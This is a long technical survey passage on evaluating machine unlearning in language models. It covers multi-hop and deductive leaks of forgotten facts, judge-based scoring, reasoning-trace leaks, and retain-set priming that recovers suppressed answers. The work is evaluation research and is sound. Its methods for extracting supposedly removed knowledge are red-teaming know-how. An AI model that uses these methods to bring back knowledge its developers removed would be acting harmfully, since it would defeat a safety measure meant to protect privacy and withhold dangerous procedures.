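|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Rule and case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| False consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | −43.9 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Other name | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Shared property | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 72.5 |

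Gradient ascent made Llama forget chained questions more thoroughly than direct ones, the reverse of what Shah and colleagues found. The forgetting rate was higher on chained questions in eight of the eighteen combinations of method and model, and lower in the other ten. A tester therefore can't assume that chained questions always reveal more retained knowledge than direct ones.

Scores often differ more between question structures than between direct questions and chains. After NPO, Llama's forgetting rate was 60.6% on chains but 26.8% on false-consequence questions. Elimination questions produced the most leaks after gradient ascent, but attention shifting seemed to suppress those leaks well. A developer could choose the structure that makes a method look best, so a report should give a score for each structure instead of one average.

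Some of these differences have little to do with the forgotten fact. A negative rate means that accuracy went up. After attention shifting, Llama answered rule-and-case questions correctly about one and a half times as often as before, although the training was meant to remove facts. Perhaps the model's way of answering had changed.

Some questions also give away their answers. One printed example from the Harry Potter set is "What do Hagrid and the giant share?", where the intended answer is that both are giants. In a false-consequence question, the premises are that any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that somebody won't learn it, and the model has to say what follows. Anyone can conclude that this person isn't Dumbledore's student without having heard of Harry Potter. Three graduates checked a sample of the questions and found that nearly all could be split into the intended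 single facts, but this doesn't establish that a model needs those facts to answer.

Results on another benchmark also depend on the unlearning method. In tests by Dahal and colleagues, NPO left Llama 3 with 39% of its original word overlap on direct questions and 67% on multi-hop questions. Their own method, NEDS, reduced the overlap to zero on both.

### Why a longer question might leak more

If a model retrieved each fact in a chained question the same way it does for a direct question, chained questions could only leak the forgotten fact less often than direct ones. Suppose an unlearned model can still retrieve the forgotten fact 28% of the time and the other fact in the chain 61% of the time. If the two retrievals are independent, it answers the chained question about 17% of the time (0.28 × 0.61). This would match the result for gradient ascent on Llama, which kept 28% of its accuracy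 on direct questions and 17% on chained ones. The rise from 20% to 40% in Shah and colleagues' experiments needs another explanation.

They propose that the model retrieves the fact in a different place. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each working on the output of the one before. In their account, when the model is asked directly about King, it retrieves his name in the middle layers, where unlearning does most of its damage. When it is asked a two-hop question, it uses the early layers to work out which book is meant and retrieves the author's name only later, by a route that unlearning has left mostly intact.

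There is some evidence that the two steps happen in order. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation from one prompt into another that asks the model to describe it. If the model then writes "John Lennon", the activation encoded Lennon. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could read the linking entity at the end of the phrase describing the first step in 46% of cases, first at layer 8.9 on average. They could read the final answer at the end of the prompt in 74% of cases, first at layer 13.5 on average.

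Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish working out the answer. In up to 66% of these cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This suggests that models sometimes work out the linking entity too late to use it, but the figure is a best case because many choices of layers were tried for each question.

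None of this work involved unlearning. The earlier *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) also found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second, the hop that matters when the forgotten fact comes last.

There is little evidence linking the layers to unlearning. Shah and colleagues compared one direct question about *The Shining* with one two-hop question about Jack Torrance. After unlearning, they could hardly ever read King's name when the model was given the direct question, but they still could with the two-hop question. They describe the comparison as a way to build intuition and leave a quantitative analysis to others. They also place the second step anywhere from layer 12 to layer 32, which includes many of the middle layers that unlearning supposedly damages.

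Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. They found the expected order on two-hop questions, but on longer ones the final answer often became readable before the entities that should lead to it. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to a three-hop question was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the second linking entity at layer 7.4. They infer that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. Shah and colleagues found the most leakage on three-hop questions, where the layer-by-layer account fits least well.

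Another, simpler explanation is that unlearning may teach a model to react to particular wording, such as the name of the person in the forget set. A question about Jack Torrance doesn't contain that wording, so it wouldn't trigger the reaction. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could take many facts that a model fails to give directly but reveals in chains, then disable early, middle and late layers in turn. If the layer explanation is right, disabling the late layers should stop the model from revealing the facts in chains.

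### Right answers that skip the fact

A right answer refutes conceptual removal only if the model needed the forgotten fact to reach it, and often the model can use a shortcut instead. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to use her birth year, 1984, to find the host. But texts about Johansson mention the United States so often that a model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born.

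Yang and colleagues checked an earlier set of questions about celebrities against a large public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The team then built a set of 7,232 questions that avoids such overlap as far as possible. Models joined facts about three times as often on a comparable set without these precautions, so shortcuts can account for most of the apparent success.

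The Jack Torrance question has the same weakness. Many texts mention Torrance and Stephen King together, so the model may go straight from the character to the author without using *The Shining* as a step. Whether the answer then counts as a leak depends, as with the space shuttle question, on what the developer promised to remove.

Biran and colleagues filter out shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. For the question about Imagine, they also have the model complete "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If either completion is "Yoko Ono", they drop the question. The river question would probably fail this check, because a model prompted for a river that runs through France may well output "the Seine". Few questions that rely on a fact as famous as the capital of France are likely to pass, so testers will find it easier to build sound multi-hop questions for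 obscure facts.

Questions with few possible answers cause a related problem. Choi and colleagues asked which continent contains the home country of the sports team Castres Olympique. The original Llama model placed the team in the United Kingdom instead of France and still answered "Europe", which counted as correct. A model that had lost the link between Louis Joseph and France could answer a continent question about him correctly in the same way, or by guessing from his name. Deleting parts of the question may not reveal this, so the tester should also ask the unlearned model continent questions about invented people and teams. If it answers "Europe" to most of those, its correct answers about real ones are weak evidence that it remembers the facts. Questions whose answer is a person, a title or a date avoid most of this problem.

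### Wrong answers that come from poor reasoning

Many models fail multi-hop questions even when they know every fact involved. Liu and colleagues looked at the MQuAKE questions for which Llama 3 8B could answer each single-fact question they were built from. It failed 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of those with three or four hops. If a model that keeps the fact fails a question half the time anyway, and a model without it nearly always fails, then one failure is only about twice as likely if the fact is gone. Qian and colleagues' three original models also did worse on multi-hop questions, answering 61% to 66% of them, compared with 82% to 85% of the direct ones.

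How often a model can combine two facts depends heavily on the type of entity that links them. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on their shortcut-free questions and required an immediate answer. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, combined 84.5% of the pairs of facts it knew when the link was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. A test with years as links would therefore make almost any model look as if it had forgotten the fact. Countries make better links, as long as the final answer isn't a continent.

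Letting the model write out its steps removes much of this difficulty. GPT-4o combined the facts in 7.6% of known pairs when it had to answer at once and 92.8% when it could reason in writing first. Shah and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts made almost no difference, as the average on two-hop questions was 26.9% with them and 27.0% without. But their original model already answered 97.2% of those questions directly, so it had little need for written steps. If the original model can answer a question only by reasoning in writing, a test that allows only an immediate answer will miss surviving facts.

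Unlearning can also damage the ability to reason. PALU, one method in the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, flattens the probabilities of the most likely words at sensitive points in a reply. After PALU was applied, Llama appeared to forget 93.0% of what it had known on MQuAKE, but its score on a general reasoning test fell to half its original value. Some of its failures on MQuAKE may therefore come from an inability to join facts. The same inability could explain part of gradient ascent's high forgetting rate on chains.

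The best control is a set of multi-hop questions that have the same structure and number of hops but don't depend on a forgotten fact, like those Choi and colleagues used. A tester should also ask separately about the other facts in each chain. If the model no longer knows that the Seine runs through Paris, its failure on the river question doesn't show whether it has forgotten the capital of France.

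A single greedy reply may also understate what the model can still do. Qian and colleagues sampled five replies to each question that Llama no longer answered after gradient ascent. At least one reply was right for 42.4% of the direct questions and 56.3% of the multi-hop ones. Some of the right replies may be lucky guesses, so this comparison needs the same control questions.

### Models that write out their reasoning

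Many newer models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and this text can reveal the forgotten fact even if the answer doesn't. A model might reason that the capital of France is Paris and that the Seine runs through Paris, then reply that it doesn't know. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reviews several 2025 studies that found that unlearning aimed only at final answers leaves forgotten content in the reasoning. It also warns that measurements of such leaks can be confounded. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for these models as removing the influence of the forget set from both the reasoning and the answer.

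Researchers usually have another model judge the reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) sorts the reasoning into four categories, three of which count as failures with different degrees of leakage. *CiPO* (2026) scores from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten knowledge. Its prompt for the judge identifies that knowledge by the answer to the question, which works for direct questions and for chains that end on the forgotten item. In the river question, the forgotten fact is an intermediate step, so the judge would look for the Seine and could overlook Paris. The tester should therefore give the judge the forgotten fact itself.

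A model's written reasoning can also help testers detect shortcuts. If the model writes that the capital of France is Paris before answering "the Seine", it has stated the forgotten fact, which is enough to show a leak. If it writes that it can't recall the capital but that the Seine is a famous French river, the right answer isn't evidence of a leak. If it names the Seine without any explanation, the tester can't tell whether it used the forgotten fact, because models can sometimes combine two facts without writing down the step that connects them.

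## Deducing the forgotten fact from facts the model keeps

In deduction, the forgotten fact is the conclusion and the premises are facts that were not targeted for removal, whereas a multi-hop question uses the forgotten fact as a premise. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Ben and Clara are siblings. If the model still names Anna as the mother of both, anyone who asks about their mothers can deduce that they are siblings, even if the model fails every direct, reworded and reverse question about siblings.

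The facts a model keeps often make the forgotten fact likely without proving it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but keeps two other facts, that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, but few people would doubt it. The paper's other example is a person who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. This person is probably the chief executive, although none of the three facts proves it.

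### Rules for an invented family

The first test of "deep unlearning", from 2024, avoids such uncertainty by using fixed rules. Deep unlearning requires that nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts a model keeps. The test describes 100 fictitious people, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. It also has 48 rules that define which relationships follow from others. The researchers trained four models to memorise the facts. They then used four unlearning methods to remove one family fact at a time, 55 in all, and checked which other facts each model still knew.

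A program does the deducing, so the language model never has to. The program lists the facts that the model still gets right, applies every rule whose premises are on the list, adds the conclusions and repeats until nothing new appears. Logicians call the result the deductive closure. If K is the full set of facts, U the facts the model has lost, R the rules and Ω the closure, then deep unlearning of a fact k requires:

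k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, k must not appear among the facts that the model keeps or among anything that follows from them.

There are usually several ways to meet this condition. Suppose Ben and Clara also share a father, David. The model then has to lose the sibling fact, one of the two facts about their mother and one of the two about their father, so four sets of three facts would work. The researchers call each of these a minimal deep unlearning set, because the target becomes available again if the model regains any fact in the set. To find these sets, the program works backwards from the target, removes a premise from every deduction that leads to it, and then puts back any fact it didn't need to remove. For more than half of the family facts, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, and blocking a single fact could require the model to lose more than ten facts.

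The test's main score, recall, is the share of facts in a minimal set that the model has lost. When there are several minimal sets, the test uses the one with the highest share. The table shows the percentage of the remaining facts that each model still knew once unlearning was strong enough to reach a recall of at least 80%. Before unlearning, the models knew nearly all of these facts. The last column shows results for the method that Eldan and Russinovich used on the Harry Potter books.

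| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

With every method, therefore, removing one fact made the model lose at least 23% of its other facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without significant damage, so the loss came from continuing to unlearn after the target itself was gone. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

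A recall of 80% doesn't guarantee that the deduction fails. A model that has lost the sibling fact and the fact about Ben's mother has lost two thirds of a minimal set, but it can still deduce the answer from the fact about his father. Deep unlearning may therefore do more harm than the table suggests. But none of the four methods used information about the rules. They trained the model only against the target fact, and it lost supporting facts as a side effect. A method that chose which supporting facts to remove might do less harm.

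Fixed rules also miss evidence. A curious reader would notice that the invented people usually have their father's surname and often their parents' birthplace, but the rules for family relationships ignore these patterns. For real facts, nobody has a complete list of rules.

### Listing what the model still affirms

Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a judge that rates how strongly the kept facts support the target. Let e be the target triple and G all the triples that the unlearned model still affirms, each with a confidence. The judge f turns these into a number. An unlearning method achieves "γ-knowledge unlearning" if:

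f(G, e) ≤ γ

In words, the judge's case for the target, built from everything the model still affirms, must be no stronger than a chosen limit γ. Nobody can list all of G, so the test collects only the part that connects the target's subject to its object:

1. The tester picks facts that the original model affirms with confidence. Wei and colleagues took 200 for each of two models from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million triples.
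2. After unlearning, the tester looks up entities within three links of the subject in the database. For each one, the tester goes through the possible relations and asks the model whether each holds, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options.
3. The tester keeps a triple if "Yes" is the most probable answer and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit. The search then continues from the new entity, along chains of up to three triples, and drops any triple that isn't on a chain to the object. The target itself stays on the list if the model still affirms it.
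4. A strong reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the list and rates from 0 to 5 how well the target follows. A rating of 3 or more means that the inference is reasonable.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If the three options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three options are equally likely. A limit of 1 bit is lenient, since it allows an even split between "Yes" and "No". Wei and colleagues chose it as a worst case, and found that a stricter limit removed supporting facts from the list and made the unlearning look more effective. They also rescaled the models' probabilities to match their actual accuracy. This mattered most for Llama 3 8B, whose average confidence error fell from 0.475 to 0.031.

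Their effectiveness score is the forgetting rate calculated from the judge's ratings and averaged over the facts, so a drop from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. They calculated it once with only the target on the list, as in a simpler test, and once with all the supporting facts. The table shows four of their results and the share of answers about unrelated neighbouring facts that stayed the same. NegGrad+ is a form of GradDiff.

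| Model, method and training format | Score, target alone | Score with supporting facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, statements | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, NegGrad+, questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+, statements | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |

The score fell when the judge saw the supporting facts in all 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up. It fell by at least a fifth in 33 of them and by more than 30% in 27. These percentages make the overestimate look larger than it usually was, because many of the scores were already tiny. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The median fall across the 40 combinations was about 0.08, and the largest was 0.30. Some fall was to be expected, because extra facts can give the judge new reasons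 to infer the target but rarely remove any.

More seriously, no method scored well while leaving at least 80% of the neighbouring answers unchanged. Among runs that met that threshold, the best score with supporting facts was 0.585 on Llama and 0.534 on Qwen. The highest scores overall came from training on the same "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" questions that the test uses, so those models may mainly have learned to avoid "Yes". Some of them stopped choosing any of the three options.

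### How much the judge contributes

The unlearned model only answers questions about single triples. The judge makes the deduction and may use knowledge or reasoning ability that the model lacks.

Wei and colleagues told the judge to treat the listed triples as true and to use no other facts. They read its reasoning on 50 lists and found no outside facts in it. Three doctoral students also rated the same 50 cases, with some triples hidden to vary the difficulty, and their average ratings correlated strongly with the judge's.

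The students' ratings were an imperfect standard, though. In one case the human rating was 0 even though the target itself was among the 47 triples listed. In another, the human rating was 4 for a chain that wrongly placed a North Carolina county inside one of its towns. The judge searched independently for a chain in that case, found only an invalid one and gave a 1.

Several of the published examples rely on inferences weaker than deduction. After unlearning, one model no longer affirmed that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers, but it still affirmed that he worked there. The judge's instructions allow a relation that is "logically similar" to the target's to count as direct support. Recovering the fact this way is closer to rewording it than to deducing it, so part of the gap between the two scores reflects unlearning that fails under paraphrase. In another example,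 the judge placed Bridgewater Township in Somerset County, New Jersey, because a neighbouring town is there, but neighbouring towns are often in different counties.

A judge that has already learned where Bridgewater is may rate this argument too highly without giving the reason in its explanation. A tester can check for this by replacing all the names with invented ones and running the judge again. If the rating drops, the judge was using its own knowledge. The tester can also give it false targets with the same kind of support, such as a township that borders a town in Somerset County but belongs to another county. A judge that rates many of these at 3 or more is too lenient.

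The model's reasoning ability needs a different check, because a capable judge may join three facts that a small model would never join by itself. A clever person questioning the model could then work out the fact, but the model wouldn't produce it unprompted. To find out whether the model can make the deduction, the tester has to ask it to write down what it can about Ben's and Clara's parents and then say how Ben and Clara are related. As with multi-hop questions, the tester should give the original model a comparable task as a control.

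The questions can also supply information. Feng and colleagues showed that some tests put the answers into the prompt. A list built from a public database has a mild form of the same problem, because the tester supplies both names and the relation, and the model only has to agree. Wei and colleagues reply that a real attacker would also start from publicly known names. This is fair for famous people and places, but somebody who had never heard of Anna wouldn't know to ask whether she is Clara's mother. Open questions, such as "Who is Clara's mother?", are a better test of what the model itself contributes.

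### Removing the supporting facts too

*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September 2026, describes DUMIC, an unlearning method based on the search for supporting facts. DUMIC first asks the original model open questions about the target's subject and follows the names in its replies until it reaches the object. It also adds names missing from the replies that a decoding tool can read from the model's activations. On Gemma 4 31B, these extra names raised the share of targets with at least one supporting chain from 76% to 93%. A second language model then discards chains that don't support the target.

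DUMIC next looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every remaining chain and has the lowest total model confidence. For example, a model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter books because Arthur is the father of both. If the model's confidence is 0.9 for the fact about Ron's father and 0.7 for the fact about Ginny's, DUMIC selects the fact about Ginny. It adds the selected facts to the forget set along with the target, and a standard method such as NPO then unlearns them.

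The developers tested DUMIC on the 100 facts from the books that had the most supporting chains. They compared it with unlearning the targets alone and with unlearning every supporting fact the search had found. The table gives the results with NPO.

| Model and facts to forget | Size of forget set | Chain score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, targets only | 100 | 0.794 | 88.9% |
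| Qwen3.5 27B, DUMIC | 236 | 0.926 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, all supporting facts | 616 | 0.965 | 64.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 100 | 0.568 | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, DUMIC | 232 | 0.700 | 90.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0% |

The chain score has the same name as Wei and colleagues' score but measures something else. A chain counts as broken and scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The perfect score on Gemma came from a collapsed model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test.

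Most of DUMIC's 0.132 gain on Qwen comes from training on more examples. When the developers enlarged the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as DUMIC's, it scored 0.893 with NPO, only 0.033 below DUMIC. At equal size, DUMIC also left fewer neighbouring answers unchanged with all five unlearning methods, by 3 to 11 percentage points. With NPO, 77.7% were unchanged, compared with 87.0% for the targets-only set. Choosing the supporting facts therefore helps a little, but the model also loses more of the knowledge it should keep.

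The model actually loses even more knowledge, because the neighbouring answers exclude the supporting facts. On Qwen, DUMIC added to the forget set 136 examples of facts that nobody had objected to. To forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, a model may also have to forget who Ginny's father is.

An average over chains can also be high even when the target can still be deduced. If nine of a fact's ten supporting chains are broken, its score is about 0.9, but anyone can still work it out from the tenth. A worst-case score, which would count a fact as forgotten only if every chain had failed, would be better. The search also misses chains. On Gemma it found 1,376 that passed the checks, compared with 2,794 from a search of all the facts extracted from the books. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search covered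 the extra targets less well.

### Removing data or keeping a fact from everyone

Researchers disagree about whether a model that allows such deductions has failed. Suppose a newspaper article reports that Ben and Clara are siblings, and the publisher has it removed from the training data. Other documents that remain in the data name Anna as the mother of both. A model retrained without the article would learn both facts about Anna and could deduce that Ben and Clara are siblings. If the aim is to remove the article's influence, an unlearned model that can make the same deduction has behaved correctly, and one that can no longer name Clara's mother has forgotten too much.

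Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, take this view of facts that appear in both the forget set and the retain set. They extracted triples from both sets in the MUSE benchmark and found that 31.7% of the facts in the news forget set, and 33.7% in the books forget set, also appeared in the matching retain set. The model is supposed to keep these facts, so a test should not penalise it for knowing them. Leaving them in the test raised the measured word overlap with the right answers from 19.7% to 26.1%, which made unlearning look less effective than it was.

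Jiang and colleagues match only identical triples, so their figures cover facts that the retain set states but not facts that it only implies. Their argument extends fairly naturally to implied facts. If a model may keep a fact because a retained document states it, there is little reason to demand that it lose a fact that two retained documents together imply.

The argument doesn't apply when the aim is to keep anyone from learning the fact. If Clara is hiding from a violent relative who knows only Ben, it doesn't matter which document reveals the connection. The same is true of a dangerous procedure that an expert could assemble from harmless pieces. The definition by Wei and colleagues fits this aim because it limits what a capable adversary can infer, wherever the premises come from. The distinction that Ren and colleagues draw between removing and suppressing knowledge doesn't settle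 the dispute, because both sides want removal but disagree about what should be removed.

Secrecy is much harder to achieve, because a model can deduce a missing fact from related facts it keeps. To stop it from deducing that Mount Fuji is a volcano, developers would have to remove its knowledge of the mountain's crater, its eruptions and a good deal of geology. If the supporting facts are public, an adversary can also look them up without the model. Removing them is worthwhile only where the model makes them appreciably easier to find or connect.

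The pass mark depends on whether the aim is secrecy or data removal. For secrecy, the judge's rating has to stay below a fixed limit, and the judge should be as strong as any likely adversary. For data removal, the rating should match the one the same judge gives a reference model. If both models get a 4, the unlearned model passes for data removal but fails for secrecy. Using the same judge for both models also cancels out much of the effect of the judge's leniency and outside knowledge.

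Conceptual removal combines two aims: removing the stored fact and making it unavailable. This works for most facts, but not for those the model can deduce. A model that never learned that Ben and Clara are siblings may still be able to deduce it from other facts it knows. If it does, the fact is available, but the deduction isn't evidence that the model still stores it.

Without a reference model, a tester can check which training documents contain the premises. If retained documents name Anna as the mother of both Ben and Clara, the deduction is legitimate under the data-removal aim. If only the deleted article named Clara's mother, the model should no longer have that premise, and retaining it is a leak under either aim.

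## Putting other text before the question

Deduction tests rely on facts the model has kept, while in-context priming adds text to the prompt before the question. This text may help the model recall a fact it still holds, or give it information it lacks. Only recall is evidence that unlearning failed, so a right answer is weaker evidence the more the text reveals about it.

| Text before the question | Example, when asking who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials | What a right answer shows |
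|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about other subjects | Three retain questions, each with its answer | The model very probably still has the fact, if the answer is hard to guess |
| A hint about the topic | "She was hanged in June 1692 and had married three times." | The model recalled the name or worked it out with the help of the hint |
| The fact itself | "The first person executed was Bridget Bishop." | The model can use what it has just read |

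### Answered questions from the retain set

A language model tends to continue the pattern of the preceding text. After three questions with short, correct answers, another short answer is more likely than "No idea". These question-answer pairs contain nothing about the forgotten fact, so they can weaken a trained refusal without revealing the answer.

Singh and colleagues adopted this idea from earlier work and made it part of their worst-case test. On LPF, the test works like this:

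1. The tester takes one of the fifteen rewordings of a forget question.
2. The tester draws three question-and-answer pairs at random from the retain set and puts them before the rewording.
3. The model replies, and the judge decides whether the reply reveals the fact.
4. The tester repeats this for the other fourteen rewordings. If any primed version reveals the fact, it counts as revealed.
5. The tester combines this result with the one for the fifteen unprimed rewordings. The fact counts as forgotten only if all thirty versions fail.

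The table shows the percentage of facts revealed by each half of the test and by the two together. The RWKU rows use nine rewordings instead of fifteen.

| Model and benchmark | Unprimed rewordings | Primed rewordings | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, LPF | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Llama after RMU, LPF | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Original Phi-3, LPF | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Phi-3 after RMU, LPF | 31 | 39 | 43 |
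| Phi-3 after JensUn, LPF | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Original Phi-3, RWKU | 74.0 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| Phi-3 after GradDiff, RWKU | 11.5 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Phi-3 after NPO, RWKU | 42.0 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

Adding the primed versions raised the original models' scores by about five points, and those of the unlearned models that Singh and colleagues tested by 0 to 14 points. Some of this increase comes from asking twice as many times. Comparing the primed and unprimed columns is fairer because they have the same number of versions. In that comparison, priming made almost no difference to the original models or to RMU on Llama, but it raised scores by about eight points for RMU on Phi-3 and for NPO.

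The three columns also show whether priming revealed more facts or just different ones. Adding the two separate scores and subtracting the combined score gives the share of facts that both methods revealed. For NPO, this is 41.2%, so priming revealed nearly all the facts that the plain rewordings did and 8.4 points more. We would expect this if the pairs made suppressed answers easier to bring out.

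For GradDiff, only 1.8% of the facts were revealed both with and without priming. Another 10.6% were revealed only with priming, and 9.7% only without it. Two unrelated sets of right answers of these sizes would overlap on about 1.4% of the facts, so GradDiff's right answers look sporadic, and another batch of unprimed rewordings might have raised the score as much as priming did. The right answers could be lucky guesses or traces of the facts that surface only occasionally.

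In the JensUn results, Phi-3 gave none of the 100 facts in response to plain rewordings of the questions, but gave three in response to the primed versions. Retained knowledge could explain those three, but so could guessing, if the model had a 0.2% chance of being right on each of the fifteen primed versions of a question.

Yüce and colleagues adopted the same protocol in June 2026 and drew a new set of retain pairs for every rewording. They argue that a truly forgotten fact should stay impossible to recover after priming. However, their results tables give only the combined score, which doesn't show how much priming added to the effect of rewording. They call the primed measure an "in-context-relearning score", but the model can't relearn a fact from pairs that don't contain it.

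Testers should check that the pairs don't contain the forgotten answer. LPF's retain questions cover neighbouring subjects, such as other space missions and eruptions, so randomly drawn pairs can give a mild hint, and a retain answer may match a forgotten one. Searching the pairs for the forgotten answer catches the worst cases. Drawing them from distant subjects, such as cookery or football, removes most of the remaining hints.

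### Added text can also hide a fact

Text before a question doesn't always help. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested whether models reproduce memorised passages when other text comes first. The added text made some passages extractable and stopped others from being extractable. In one comparison across three models, relevant text made the memorised continuation less probable than random text did in 48% to 57% of cases, so relevant text had no reliable advantage.

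*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that worked examples can also interfere with recall. It gives models a science problem either alone or after ten examples that pair measurements with a numerical answer. A model given the examples may look for a pattern in the numbers instead of recalling the relevant formula. Priming with three trivia questions offers less of a pattern to follow but can still lower a score. On RWKU's fill-in-the-blank items, the milder gradient ascent model revealed 67.9% of the facts without priming and 63.9% with it. A model that fails a primed question may still answer the plain one, so a tester should run both.

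### Hints about the topic

A hint can help a model recall a fact without stating that fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before they answer factual questions. This reasoning tended to list possible answers and related facts, and rarely derived the answer in several steps. The researchers collected the facts the model had recalled, removed statements that explicitly linked the right answer to the question, and gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash as context. The model did considerably better with these facts than with dummy text, even with its reasoning switched off. The paper calls this factual priming and compares it to how one idea helps people recall related ones.

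The same hint may also help a model that never learned the fact. If a tester removes only explicit links, the answer may still be in the list, perhaps as one of several candidates, so the model only has to recognize it rather than recall it. A hint about a woman who had married three times doesn't name Bridget Bishop, but it may help a model choose between several names it associates with Salem. The plot summaries in the Harry Potter audit raise the same problem, because a model that had never read the books could still use a summary to write a more convincing continuation.

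A tester can avoid supplying information by having the unlearned model write its own hints. The tester asks it to list facts about the Salem trials, then puts the list before the question. If the tester doesn't edit the list, any help it provides comes from the model's own weights. Hints from the original model are riskier because that model still has the fact and may include part of it.

A failed hint is weak evidence that a model has forgotten a fact, because hints don't always work even when they include part of the answer. When Singh and colleagues added the first few letters of the answer to their LPF questions, they recovered 13% of the facts from the RMU model, compared with 14% without the letters. Perhaps the model treated the letters as part of the user's question rather than the start of its own reply.

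### Supplying the fact itself

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using removed knowledge. Language models can learn from their prompts, so a user can put the knowledge back. The paper calls this "ununlearning" and writes it roughly as:

M(x) ≈ M̂(c + x)

Here x is a question about the removed knowledge, and c is text put before it that reintroduces that knowledge. With the right c, the unlearned model M̂ answers much as the original model M did.

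The paper's main example is a model that has to forget what a tiger is. In the example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Removing the concept of a tiger leaves "big", "striped" and "cat" in place, because the model needs them for other purposes. A user can then define a tiger in those terms in the prompt and ask questions about it. Removing those concepts as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

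The argument applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training, and no unlearning method can remove more than leaving the word out would. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent certain uses also have to filter prompts and replies. They don't think filtering is a complete solution either, because whether a request is harmful can depend on context, and someone can split a harmful request into innocent parts. Training a model to treat a subject as off limits requires developers to foresee the harmful requests, and a user can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

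The argument uses invented examples instead of experiments, but it depends on little more than the premise that models can use information in their prompts. The argument matters most for skills and procedures. If a user supplies a definition and the model combines it with chemistry it has learned, the user may get something new and dangerous. If a user writes that Bridget Bishop was the first person executed at Salem and then asks for the name, the answer adds nothing. Shumailov and colleagues also limit their argument to preventing unwanted uses, excluding privacy. If somebody's address is no longer in the weights, a user who already has it can still type it into a prompt, but the model hasn't disclosed it.

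A correct answer after the prompt has supplied the fact shows a limit on what unlearning can achieve. It isn't evidence that the model kept the fact, because a model that never learned it would also answer correctly. In conceptual removal, "unavailable by any route" has to exclude routes where the user supplies the fact.

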